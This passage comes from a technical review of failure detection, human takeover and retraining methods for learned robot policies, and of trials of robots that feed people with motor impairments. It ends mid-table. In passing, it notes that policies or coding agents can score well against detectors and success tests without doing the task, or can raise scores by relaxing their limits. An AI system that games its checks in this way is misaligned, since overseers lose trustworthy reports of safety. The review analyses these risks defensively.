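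*SAFE* has the largest of these robot datasets, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and putting a knife on a plate. The policy was a vision-language-action model, and the researchers kept three tasks out of the detector's training to test whether it could recognise failures on new tasks. In simulation, the detector scored a failed run on a new task higher than a successful one about 78% of the time. On the real robot, none of the detectors they tried did so more than 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They attribute this to the real failures being more varied, which made the activations separate less cleanly.

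In the simulated tests, successful runs stopped when the robot finished, while failed runs continued to the time limit, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would have looked perfect. To avoid this, the researchers scored all runs of a task at the same early cut-off.

Seligmann and colleagues tested two newer vision-language-action models on six real tasks, with roughly 80 runs of each policy. They summarised performance over all thresholds in one number, which is 1 if the detector scores every failure higher than every success. Their detector that combines plan disagreement and activations reached 1.00 on a kitchen task with the model X-VLA, but only 0.63 on a task with cups using π0.5. On a task with blocks, also using π0.5, the combination got 0.81, which was better than activations alone (0.73) but worse than plan disagreement alone (0.95). The combination was more consistent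 across tasks, which is useful when nobody knows what kind of failure to expect.

### How much warning

An alarm must come early enough to be useful. Xu and colleagues found that Sentinel's disagreement test took 1.45 seconds per step when it sampled 256 plans, while their own score took about 0.04 seconds. A spoon moving at 0.10 metres per second travels 14.5 centimetres in 1.45 seconds. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the disagreement test usually raised its alarm after a successful run would have finished. Agia and colleagues, however, say the test requires negligible computation.

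Seligmann and colleagues' faster-to-compute disagreement test reacts slowly because each new reading counts for only a tenth of its smoothed score. A sudden, lasting disagreement takes about seven updates to reach half its full effect. Checking video with GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average in 2024. Newer models may be much faster, but Agia and colleagues intended this check only for failures that are not urgent, such as a robot that has stalled.

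Most of these alarms also go off only after a failure has begun. In the real-robot examples shown in *SAFE*, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. *FailureSpot* (2026) tries to identify when a failure starts, which at least makes the delay measurable. A short delay does little harm if the robot drops a carrot, but if a fork has reached someone's gums, even a fast force monitor would struggle to react in time, and a video check would be far too late.

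### New homes and new users

The 5% guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. To test what happens when they don't, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it, and for the spill they used a green towel when the training data had only white and grey ones. Most of their detectors did worse with thresholds from the original setting, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The successful runs in the new settings were often slow or jerky, so the alarms were somewhat reasonable, but a carer who kept getting them would soon turn the detector off.

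*SAFE* had a milder version of this problem. After calibration on familiar tasks, its false alarms on new tasks exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. No other detector in the comparison consistently met the target either.

Even in the same room, a new user can raise Sentinel's disagreement score when nothing is going wrong. The score is a running total, so it could roughly double if someone takes twice as long to open their mouth. Xu and colleagues got better results by recalibrating on successful runs from each new setting. In a home, a 5% target would require at least 19 successful mouthfuls with each new user, and someone would have to supervise the robot until then. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make training and calibration more robust to such changes.

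Retraining the policy also changes the robot's runs. Wan and colleagues explain in their survey that a detector's calibration can become invalid if developers train the policy to satisfy the detector, because training pushes the robot towards behaviour that the detector wrongly accepts. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Asking before acting

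KnowNo, a system by Ren and colleagues, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. A language model proposes several actions, and the robot asks a person if more than one remains plausible after calibration.

Suppose someone says "bring me my cup", and the model gives a probability of 0.55 to the tea mug, 0.35 to their denture cup and 0.10 to a glass. Developers could calibrate the system with 99 earlier requests whose right answers are known. For each request, they would subtract the probability the model gave to the right answer from one. If the 95th smallest result is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.25. Both the mug and the denture cup meet that threshold, so the robot asks which one the person wants.

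Here 5% is the upper limit on the chance of leaving out the right action, which is the mistake that matters. Developers can get this guarantee because each calibration request comes with its correct answer. As before, the guarantee covers only requests similar to the calibration ones, and a robot could meet it by keeping every option and asking every time. It also covers only the choice of action, so a robot that correctly picks the tea mug can still spill the tea.

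### Which verdicts to believe

Wan and colleagues use the word "verifier" for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, which includes failure detectors. They sort about 150 verifiers into four families by where the judgment comes from:

- people who score runs, compare them or step in;
- rules written in advance, such as a temporal-logic formula or a safe set;
- separate trained models, such as GPT-4o judging a video;
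- signals that the robot's own policy or world model already computes, such as its activations or the disagreement between its plans.

The survey finds that the easier a verdict is to get, and the earlier and more often it comes, the less it tends to reveal about whether the task is going well. A policy's own signals are very easy to get, but they measure whether its behaviour is normal by the policy's own standard, so they can miss a failure that looks familiar. People understand what the task is for, but cannot check ten actions a second. A force limit is a partial exception because its verdict is easy to get, immediate and trustworthy, but it covers only force. The survey bases this finding on a comparison of how the 150 methods work, not on running them all through the same test.

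Researchers check verifiers by measuring agreement with human labels, by training a policy with the verifier to see whether it improves, or by searching for behaviour that scores well without doing the task. Agreement is the easiest to measure, but it can be misleading. A verifier that matches human labels 95% of the time might make all its mistakes by missing failures. Papers rarely report how often the human labels are wrong, and agreement on one kind of recording may not carry over to others. Wan and colleagues describe one verifier whose accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and videos generated by a world model. They also say that robotics still lacks a shared benchmark for finding behaviour that scores well without doing the task.

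Labels could limit how well a care robot detects failures. Someone labelling a feeding video can see whether the food arrived, but usually not how hard the spoon pressed.

### What to do after an alarm

*SAFE* lists three responses to an alarm: stopping, backing up or asking for help. A person can also take over, and the recording of their actions can become training data. But someone still has to decide what the robot does in the seconds before help arrives.

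Stopping is a sensible default when a robot is stacking blocks, but not when it has a fork in someone's mouth or has pulled a sleeve halfway up their arm.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) has the robot retrace its arm's recent motion before the same policy resumes control. This needs no extra demonstrations. However, a sleeve that slid over the elbow on the way up may catch on the way back. The policy is also unchanged, so it could repeat its mistake. An earlier method by Du and colleagues avoids behaviour that has recently failed, but requires another learned model to track progress.

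In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot that drops an object suspends its policy, returns to its starting pose and opens its gripper. It then finds the object, tries to grasp it and checks the gripper's width to see whether it is holding anything. If the grasp fails, the robot moves to a fallback pose before opening the gripper again. In a dressing task, returning to the starting pose or opening the gripper could be dangerous if the robot were supporting the person's forearm.

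Recovery can also start too late. In one failure in *RESETTLE*, a bowl hit a drawer and fell, but recovery began only after the arm had moved on, and the robot never dealt with the bowl. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) tests recovery separately from ordinary success, measuring whether the robot can still reach its original goal after something has gone wrong. A feeding robot would meet that standard even if it jabbed someone's cheek before delivering the food.

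Planning the fallback before the robot needs it would be safer. Wan and colleagues describe a simulation by Thumm and Althoff in which a robot arm learned to work near recorded human movements. A safety layer allowed an action only if the arm could stop completely before the person could come within its reach. That rule cannot work unchanged for feeding or dressing, where the person has to be within reach. A feeding robot could instead enter the mouth only when it can withdraw without relying on the learned policy.

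Among the fallback systems described here, only those for a PR2 feeding robot involve physical care. In *Towards Assistive Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2016), the robot stopped or corrected itself after an alarm, and it pulled its arm back if it heard a loud, unexpected sound during feeding. Users could label each attempt afterwards, which gave the detector more training data. A later version, in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), stopped and returned its arm to the starting pose. When eight people with motor impairments tried it, however, the researchers made the detector less sensitive to avoid false alarms. They did so because they were not studying detection and an experimenter stood ready with a stop button. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well the alarm and the retreat would protect someone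 eating without an experimenter nearby.

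## Experiments on correcting and updating robots after training

When a robot gets stuck with a sleeve halfway up someone's arm, a carer may take the controls and finish the job. Developers can use the recording to retrain the policy, because it shows what to do in a situation the original demonstrations didn't cover. The constraints may also need to change, for example when the person's shoulder gets stiffer. Either kind of update can cause new problems while fixing the original one.

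### The takeover loop

DAgger has a demonstrator label the situations that a partly trained policy reaches, which is awkward for human demonstrators. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that people often have to choose actions without being in control. In some versions, control switches at random between the person and the policy at every step. This switching can feel like a lag in the controls and make people overcorrect.

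Their alternative gives the person uninterrupted control:

1. Train a first policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Run the policy while a person watches.
3. When the person thinks the situation is becoming unsafe, they take over and steer back to safety.
4. Record the person's actions during the takeover, then return control to the policy.
5. Add these recordings to all the earlier data, retrain and repeat.

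Kelly and colleagues tried this on a car weaving between stationary cars, in simulation and with a real car avoiding simulated obstacles. Each method started with 10,000 recorded actions and added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger or behaviour cloning. *Robot Learning on the Job* describes Sirius, a 2022 system that applied takeovers to robot arms already in use.

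The person has to notice the danger and react in time. Kelly and colleagues say their method is unsuitable where the expert cannot do so quickly. If a spoon moves at 0.10 metres per second and the carer needs a second to see the problem and grab the controls, the spoon travels 10 centimetres, which is the whole keep-away distance used earlier.

A late takeover also produces poor training data. The method records only what the person does after taking over, so the new data shows how to retreat from the cheek but not that moving toward it was a mistake. The retrained policy may approach the cheek again and then retreat.

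The carer may also take over because of something the sensors miss, such as the feel of the person's arm stiffening. The retrained policy then cannot learn when to repeat the correction.

### Robots that ask for help

A carer who has to watch every mouthful might as well hold the spoon. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore let the robot decide when to ask for help. It asks in two cases. The first is an unfamiliar situation, which it detects by training several policies on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions disagree. The second is a familiar situation in which the robot will probably fail:

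$$\text{risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a),$$

where $Q$ estimates the chance of completing the task after action $a$ in situation $s$, with later success counting for less. One of their examples is a utensil close to someone's mouth, which the robot may have seen many times but which still requires precision.

The operator sets how often the robot may ask for help, such as at 1% of steps. The system then sets each threshold so that the same percentage of the situations the policy has visited exceed it. After a person takes over, the robot resumes only when its action is close to the person's and the estimated risk is below its usual median.

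Hoque and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it expects its action to differ from the person's. The table shows how often each trained policy succeeded.

| Method | Who decides on a takeover | Alone | With help available | Human actions per training run |
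|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | nobody | 24 of 100 | not tested | none |
| SafeDAgger | robot | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | robot | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | person | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | robot | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 43.6 |

ThriftyDAgger did best without human help, but it also collected about twice as many human actions per successful training run as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. On a real surgical robot threading a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 12 of 15 runs and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behaviour cloning never succeeded. With a person available to take over, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded every time, so a perfect record under supervision is weak evidence of how well a robot will work without a carer present.

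Ten people then supervised three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants using ThriftyDAgger played a memory game between the robots' requests for help, while those using HG-DAgger had to watch constantly. The success rates are out of date because these experiments used small policies that predate current vision-language-action models, but someone still has to decide who watches the robot.

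My main worry about using this method for care is that the budget controls how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how often it needs it. If a bad update doubled the estimated risk of every situation, the recalculated threshold would double too, and the robot would ask about as often as before. Hoque and colleagues suggest a smaller budget at night, when fewer operators are available. That would be dangerous for someone who needs help getting to the toilet at 3 a.m., unless the robot also attempted less.

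Later systems combine takeovers with the failure detectors described earlier. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) presents Sirius-Fleet, which retrains both the policy and its anomaly predictors after each round of use. In *ARMADA* (2025), the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. ARMADA started from a higher rate, partly because it rewinds the robot before a person takes over, so its rate had further to fall. The rate can fall because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because the detector misses more of them, so it is an ambiguous measure of safety.

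### Learning from failed attempts

*$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025) describes RECAP, a method for improving a vision-language-action model with its own attempts as well as human corrections. After each attempt, a person labels it a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the total reward still to come, using

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

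where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. In a successful attempt, the value is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left.

The system uses these predictions to judge individual movements. Suppose a feeding robot is 100 steps from success. Ten steps later it should be 90 away, but it has knocked the bowl and is now 150 away. The movement's "advantage" is

$$A = -10 + (-150) - (-100) = -60,$$

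so the system labels it negative. The policy trains on both good and bad movements, each with its label, and in use it always receives the label "positive". Unlike HG-DAgger, this can teach the robot that the approach before a late takeover was a mistake.

The researchers tested RECAP on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On espresso and a varied set of laundry, it more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after training on selected demonstrations. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. However, the training took considerable effort, with each of two rounds of box assembly using 600 attempts without help and 360 with takeovers.

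The reward measures success and speed but not force. A robot that delivered a mouthful in 15 seconds and pressed with 12 newtons would score higher than one that took 20 seconds and pressed with 3. Developers could add a penalty for force if the robot measures it. Without that penalty, repeated updates could make a feeding robot faster and rougher while its success rate rose.

### Corrections that teach bad habits

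RECAP labels every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* acknowledges that this is reasonable only if the person always corrects well. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, warns that policies can pick up hesitant, inefficient or mistaken behaviour from human takeovers. It uses a learned value function to favour the better actions, and its performance on real tasks improved over several rounds.

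Deciding which actions are better is harder in care. If a carer pauses because the person grimaced, a value function that measured only progress would score the pause as wasted time. Removing the pause from the training data would discard one of the few recorded examples of someone responding to discomfort.

*BEE* (2026) does not treat corrections as actions to copy. A "correction model" predicts how a person would change the policy's action and how much that change would vary. It does this separately for each part of the action, such as vertical and sideways movement, and keeps the policy closer to the person where the corrections are more consistent. The weight is one over the variance:

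$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If people's corrections to a spoon's position have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres in height and 10 millimetres sideways, height gets 25 times as much weight as sideways position. In the reported experiments, BEE averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also needed the least human intervention on all three real-world tasks.

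Corrections can be consistent but still wrong. If one carer always presses a washcloth too hard, the corrections have low variance, so the method keeps the policy especially close to that habit. Comparing corrections from several carers would help, unless they all learned the same habit or all used a controller that gave no sense of touch.

Tired operators could be more likely to take over late and make poor corrections. In Hoque and colleagues' study, people reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger than when they had to watch the robot constantly. However, each method ran for only 350 steps and the participants were aged 18 to 37, so we can infer little about a relative supervising a robot at breakfast after a bad night's sleep. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) lists the burden of monitoring as a problem for future work.

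### Learning with less supervision

Another option is to let the robot practise without someone ready to take over. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMimic*, start with one video of a person doing a household task:

1. Software splits the video into stages, such as walking to a drawer and opening it, and estimates the person's movements.
2. The robot generates possible actions close to those movements.
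3. Networks trained in simulation estimate the risk of each action, including collisions, excessive force and a lost grip.
4. The robot carries out the least risky action, or reverses its last one if none seems safe enough.
5. If it runs out of safe options, it goes back and tries a different grasp.

A vision-language model checks whether each stage has succeeded. The robot took about 15 minutes on average to work out each stage that involved handling an object. It attempted seven tasks five times each and completed each task in at least 40% of attempts. Copying the person's movements directly never completed a whole task.

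Human observers judged 0.6% of SafeMimic's actions unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without the risk check. But exploration takes many actions, and if each carried an independent 0.6% risk, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 would be 45%. Bahety and colleagues also note that the simulations must resemble the real situation, that engineers have to list the possible failures in advance, and that the robot cannot undo events such as dropping an object. A robot that practised dressing people this way could tear someone's skin and would be unable to undo the injury.

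*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the process. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, first use human feedback to build movement limits, a test for success and a way to reset the task. The researchers then freeze these parts, and the agents change the training methods, run the robots and keep what works. At the time of the study, the agents could run commands without human approval for each step.

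The researchers used up to eight stations with two arms each, for tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Breaking a movement limit ended the attempt and triggered a reset, and a separate limit capped the gripper's force. The agents reached near-perfect pin insertion in about 40 minutes with eight stations, compared with more than 90 minutes with one. Simulation results poorly predicted how well the agents would do on real robots. All three agents solved a block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed at the real version.

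The reported 99% success rate allows up to eight tries per run. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99%. The 44% is only an illustration, because the robot can respond to its earlier failures. Taking up to eight tries is acceptable when the robot is handling a pin, but not when it is putting a fork in someone's mouth.

Freezing the limits and the success test is still a good idea for care robots, because it stops the program that improves the policy from raising its score by relaxing them. But a task that involves a person cannot be reset automatically. Xiao and colleagues' force limit also protects the robot and the parts it handles, so a limit that keeps the gripper from breaking could still allow enough force to bruise a hand.

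### A dozen demonstrations

Homes provide much less data than these experiments used. *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a set of slides by Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche on a project to help older people live at home, says that even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for, and that there is no simulator of the home. SafeMimic needs only one video, but it relies on risk networks trained on simulated scenes that may not resemble a particular bedroom. RECAP's box assembly used 960 attempts in each round. A robot feeding someone 90 mouthfuls a day would take more than ten days to make that many attempts.

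People at home also make mistakes when they demonstrate tasks. Begum and colleagues remove bad demonstrations, or bad parts of them, before training. They say it is still unclear how to do this automatically while discarding as little as possible. Removing three of 12 demonstrations loses a quarter of the data. They can guarantee that the policy reaches the right place, but not that the arm then does the task correctly. They also leave open whether it is better to train the policy with safety constraints or to add a safety filter afterwards.

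### Changing limits by speaking

A person who cannot demonstrate a movement may still be able to say what was wrong with it. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) tested this in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* with ten adults who had partial or complete paralysis. The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. The robot drove itself, but a person remotely controlled its arm. The study left out feeding and handing objects to someone.

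Participants described what they liked and disliked, and a language model turned their comments into rules for how fast the robot moves, how close it comes, and how often it announces what it is doing. Each rule is a small decision tree. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but a larger one when it approaches the person's weaker side. The system produced ten versions of the rules, and a second language model selected the one with the best logical structure.

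Speaking or typing took an average of 6 minutes 16 seconds. A questionnaire was faster, at 4 minutes 10 seconds, but participants rated it more mentally and physically demanding. Choosing between pairs of settings took far longer, and after 30 minutes participants had completed only about 41 of 153 comparisons.

Participants generally approved of their rules, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe. But Shankar and colleagues never ran the rules on a robot, so their study shows that people can express these preferences easily, not that the resulting behaviour is safe. The second language model was also told to ignore clinical logic, so it could give full marks to a neat rule that told the robot to approach quickly. All the participants could speak or type, and even they might struggle to give feedback with a spoon in their mouth.

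Changing a safety filter while the robot is moving can also force a sudden movement. Suppose the spoon is 12 centimetres from someone's face, the minimum distance is 10, and they say "not so close". If the system raises the minimum to 15, $h$ drops from 0.02 to −0.03 metres. With a gain of 2 per second, the filter immediately requires the spoon to back away at 0.06 metres per second or faster, even if the person's hand is behind it. It would be safer to stop the approach first and raise the minimum once the spoon is clear.

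Requests that loosen a limit need more caution. If someone says "hurry up", a language model might raise the spoon's speed to 0.25 metres per second. The controller can prevent this by treating the preference as a choice below a fixed ceiling:

$$v_{\text{allowed}} = \min\{v_{\text{preferred}},\ v_{\max}\}.$$

The earlier calculation for a blunt blow to the jaw muscle gave a maximum speed of 0.13 metres per second when the head is against a headrest, so the spoon would move no faster than that. Shankar and colleagues similarly intend the robot's own low-level limits to override the generated rules.

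A limit that nobody can change would also fail some users, such as the man in *WAFFLE* who needed food placed inside his mouth. Someone, preferably a therapist who knows how he swallows, has to be able to approve an exception for him and then test the robot with the new limit. The robot should not change the limit just because it misheard a sentence.

### Checking what an update broke

Retraining can damage a skill that worked before. Suppose two people share a feeding robot. One wants the spoon to stop 3 centimetres outside her mouth, and the robot has 100 recordings of this. The other needs it to stop 1 centimetre inside his mouth, and a carer adds ten corrections to show this. If the policy cannot tell the two people apart, minimizing the squared error makes the spoon stop at the average position, 2.6 centimetres outside the mouth, and he still cannot eat. If developers count each correction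 ten times, the spoon stops 1 centimetre outside, which is now wrong for both people.

HG-DAgger keeps all the old recordings, which reduces the risk that new data will erase an old skill. RECAP restarts each round from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's version, because the researchers found this helped avoid drift. Even so, the first update to box assembly raised the success rate but lowered the number of successes per hour, a setback that a developer who checked only the success rate would have missed. The second update then doubled the hourly figure.

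That comparison covered the task the robot was learning. The papers on HG-DAgger, ThriftyDAgger, RECAP, SafeMimic and ENPIRE do not report repeating a fixed set of safety tests on the robot's other skills after every update. They therefore provide little evidence about whether teaching a robot to wipe a table, for example, could make it worse at feeding someone.

Such regression tests can need a lot of data. If an update raised the failure rate from 1% to 3% of mouthfuls, developers would need roughly 760 mouthfuls with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. At 90 mouthfuls a day, that would take more than eight days per version. Developers should not collect this data by letting a possibly worse robot feed someone, so most of it would have to come from simulation and manikins.

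An easier first check is to run the new policy on stored recordings and count how often its commands would break a force, speed or distance limit. Developers could include recordings of every situation that led to a takeover, and reject an update that repeats an old mistake. This can catch a bad command in a familiar situation within minutes. Tests on recordings miss compounding errors, so the update would still need tests on a real arm before the robot used it near anyone's face.

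## Trials of robots that feed people

Robots have fed whole meals to people who cannot feed themselves, in offices, in a cafeteria and at home. These trials show far more about what goes wrong at a real meal than simulations do. But they are weak evidence about imitation learning, because engineers programmed almost all the movements near the mouth.

### From fixed motions to finding the mouth

Most commercial feeders replay fixed motions. The user presses a button or moves a joystick, and the arm scoops food from a set place and stops at a set point in front of the face. The user has to lean forward to eat. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator*, the 2019 study of the PR2 robot, describes a partial exception called Obi. A carer moves Obi's arm by hand to show where the food should go, which is a very simple case of learning from demonstration. Obi then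 returns to that point even if the user's mouth has moved. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, reports that only Obi and one other commercial robot feeder, Neater Eater, are still on sale. It suggests that the others may have failed because their fixed motions dropped food, missed it or strained people's necks.

The PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, held a bowl in one hand and a spoon or fork in the other. It found the user's face with a camera and by default placed the tip of the utensil 4 centimetres inside the mouth. Users could shift that point a centimetre at a time.

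Ten able-bodied people tried the robot, including the lead author, who ate with it on 22 days and recorded 16 failures in 444 attempts. The causes included a camera fault, false alarms, a frozen system and utensil collisions. Nine people with motor impairments also used it. One of them, Henry Evans, who is quadriplegic and cannot speak, fed himself yogurt at home over three days. The other eight ate in the laboratory, where the robot succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts and failed once, when someone accidentally pressed the stop button. The researchers had asked each of the eight to take 20 portions, or 160 in total, and the paper does not explain why it reports only 100 attempts.

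Some of the robot's protections were weaker in these trials than its design suggests, although the arm was still fairly soft. The researchers made the failure detector less sensitive for the eight laboratory participants. They also stopped the arm's controller from responding to contact on its touch-sensitive sleeve, because false readings could have changed the arm's motion. To save time, the robot stored the position of the mouth after the first successful mouthful and reused it, so a user who had slumped since then had to ask for a new estimate.

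### The Washington safety design

Nanavati and colleagues' own system, presented in 2025, came from the University of Washington and uses a lighter arm that fits on a wheelchair, a hospital table or a tripod. The user taps a piece of food in a camera image on a phone or tablet. The robot spears it, looks for the user's face and moves the fork in a straight line to a chosen distance from the mouth. Several protections work together:

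- A force sensor on the fork stops the movement above 1 newton on the way to the face, about 50 newtons while spearing food, and 4 newtons the rest of the time.
- A watchdog program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and stop button are connected and that nobody has pressed the button. The robot stops if it receives no "all clear" from the watchdog for half a second.
- The user has a stop button within reach and can also pause the robot from the app.
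- The route planner treats the person and the wheelchair as obstacles. It also adds a virtual wall about 30 centimetres in front of the face for movements that are not supposed to reach the mouth.

One newton is roughly the weight of 100 grams, so the threshold near the face is strict. The Fraunhofer volunteer with the most sensitive jaw felt pain at 3.9 newtons, almost exactly the threshold for other movements. Nanavati and colleagues describe their thresholds as far below the limits in the standard for collaborative robots. That is true of the two lower thresholds, but the highest, 50 newtons, is not far below the standard's 65-newton limit for the jaw. This should matter less because the highest threshold applies only when the fork is at the plate.

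A force threshold also does not limit pressure. If a single tine with a tip of half a square millimetre carries the whole newton, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, well above any pressure limit for the jaw muscle.

The fork approaches the mouth at up to 0.12 metres per second, so if the watchdog crashed during the approach, the half-second rule would also let the fork travel another 6 centimetres before the robot stopped. The force threshold should still work during that time, unless the same fault has disabled it.

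The researchers and a community researcher together listed likely problems. The community researcher, a man with quadriplegia, helped design the system until his death in 2023.

| The person | The robot | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| no longer wants the bite | hits an object | food falls off the fork |
| gets drawn into a conversation | fails to detect the food | person, robot and plate are in unexpected positions |
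| cannot eat, for example because of a cough | fails to pick up the food | the local network fails |
| takes only part of the bite | fails to detect the face | the phone or tablet fails |
| presses the wrong button | stops too far from the face | noise defeats voice control |

This is a good list of what interrupts a meal, and it includes conversation, which a programmer might not have thought of. But it leaves out some things that could injure someone, such as choking or a fork that comes too close to the face, though it does include a fork that stops too far away.

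### Six meals outside the laboratory

Five people with motor impairments and a second community researcher each ate one meal with the system in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. They chose their own food, including pizza, salmon and chocolate cake. The robot picked up food in 137 of 182 attempts (75%). For five of the six people, it always brought the fork to where they could eat from it, and for the sixth it did so 94% of the time. A typical mouthful took between one and nearly two and a half minutes.

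The users resolved 47 problems themselves through the app, often by pressing "retry" or going back a step. Nearly half of these came from one meal in which pop-up windows kept covering the controls. Researchers intervened 24 times, for example to straighten the fork in the gripper, move the plate or restart the software.

The arm twice made an extremely large, unexpected movement. The first time, a researcher pressed the emergency stop but nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the controllers from the computer. The team later replaced the button's worn adapter. The watchdog, which was supposed to check that the button was connected, evidently had not detected this fault. The second time, the community researcher pressed the button and the robot stopped immediately.

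The team then set a limit on how far the joints could turn. In the next participant's meal, the only route the planner could find in time exceeded the limit, so the robot could not move. A researcher stopped the software, raised the limit and restarted it. Changing a safety limit during a meal should require new tests, but without the change the robot would have stayed still with the participant's food on its fork.

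During another meal, the fork missed the food and stayed pressed against the plate. The force was above the threshold, so every later movement failed, including the one that would have lifted the fork, and researchers had to raise the arm by hand. They then programmed the robot to move up a centimetre if a movement failed while it was picking up food. That fix does not apply when the fork is pressed against a person's cheek. A force threshold can stop a robot from pushing harder but also prevent it from backing away, so someone has to test whether it can withdraw when the fork is already touching something.

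One man pressed "back" by mistake and the arm withdrew, but because of a fault in the app, the automatic setting then detected his face and brought the fork straight back to it. He sent the arm away again, and the researchers corrected the fault before the next participant.

The force sensor also lost its wireless connection several times. In at least one meal this stopped the robot at once, as the designers intended, which was the right response because the sensor protects the user's face.

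### Ten meals in one home

The second community researcher, a 43-year-old man who is paralysed from high in the neck, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days, some in his wheelchair and some in bed. In six of the ten meals, the robot delivered at least 80% of the mouthfuls without him steering it. In five, it picked up at least 80% by itself. He steered the arm through much of the rest.

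The robot had problems in the home that it had not had on campus. Light reflecting off the user's forehead made it detect faces where there were none, so a carer put a cap on him. In some lighting, face detection was so unreliable that he refused to let the robot approach on its own, because he did not want the fork near his eyes. The fork always came in at eye level, however he adjusted the settings.

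To eliminate the camera errors, he stored a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth. He could then deliver each bite with one button and no face detection, but the robot could no longer detect when his head had moved. He could judge that risk because he could see the fork coming and knew how far he could move. A carer who copied the setting for someone less alert would be taking a much larger risk.

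An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised the user's independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning that a carer stands by and helps occasionally. The safety arrangements also relied on a carer standing by, and a researcher monitored the software at every meal.

### Food placed inside the mouth

People who cannot lean forward cannot take food from a robot that stops outside the mouth. Feel the Bite, a 2024 system, places the food inside the mouth. It tracks the person's head throughout the approach and uses a controller that gives way on contact. According to Nanavati and colleagues' comparison of feeding robots, it fed 13 people with motor impairments, one of them outside the laboratory, with two kinds of food and 7 to 13 bites each per session.

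In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) built this method into a robot that also offers drinks and holds a cloth for wiping the mouth. They first interviewed 19 care recipients and the team's two community researchers, who together requested 46 types of adjustment. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until just before it reached the head. Another, who has a tracheostomy, has to eat slowly. By the team's own count, FEAST can meet 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for the Washington system.

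The two community researchers then had three meals each at home. One has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food from the fork. The other has a spinal cord injury and needs the food placed inside his mouth. One of his meals was only a protein shake, so the study tested the fork at five of the six meals.

| Action | Person who leans forward | Person fed inside the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up food | 58 of 64 | 48 of 58 |
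| Delivering food | 37 of 40 | 33 of 36 |
| Delivering a drink | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

Experimenters stepped in 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of problems with the hardware or the web page. Four of these interventions were caused by a damaged marker on the mug's handle at the first meal. The users recovered from other failures themselves. When the robot failed to deliver a bite and did not detect the failure, it went back to the plate for more with the food still on the fork. The users learned to tell it to spear an empty part of the plate so that it would try to deliver the same bite again.

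FEAST lets people change the robot's behaviour in ordinary language, but Jenamani and colleagues limit what the language model can alter. Settings such as speed must stay within fixed ranges. The model can add only a pause, a wait for a gesture or a retreat, and the retreat must start from an arm position that the team has tested. These limits prevent dangerous settings, but the model can still misinterpret a request. When one user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, the model applied the change to the fork and the cloth too. The user discovered the mistake by asking the robot how it was set up, and corrected it after several attempts.

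As a last resort, the fork's holder is designed to snap at a weak point under excessive force, which disconnects the person from the arm and leaves only the tip in the mouth. A soft silicone fork reduces the risk further, and the man who needed food placed inside his mouth used one at every meal. The paper states that feeding outside the mouth is restricted to the silicone fork, but the other participant ate that way with a metal one. The restriction was probably meant for feeding inside the mouth.

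### What the robots had learned

The three systems for which the division is clear used learning mainly to recognise things.

| System | Learned from data | Programmed |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 | detecting faces, detecting failures | scooping, the path into the mouth, withdrawal |
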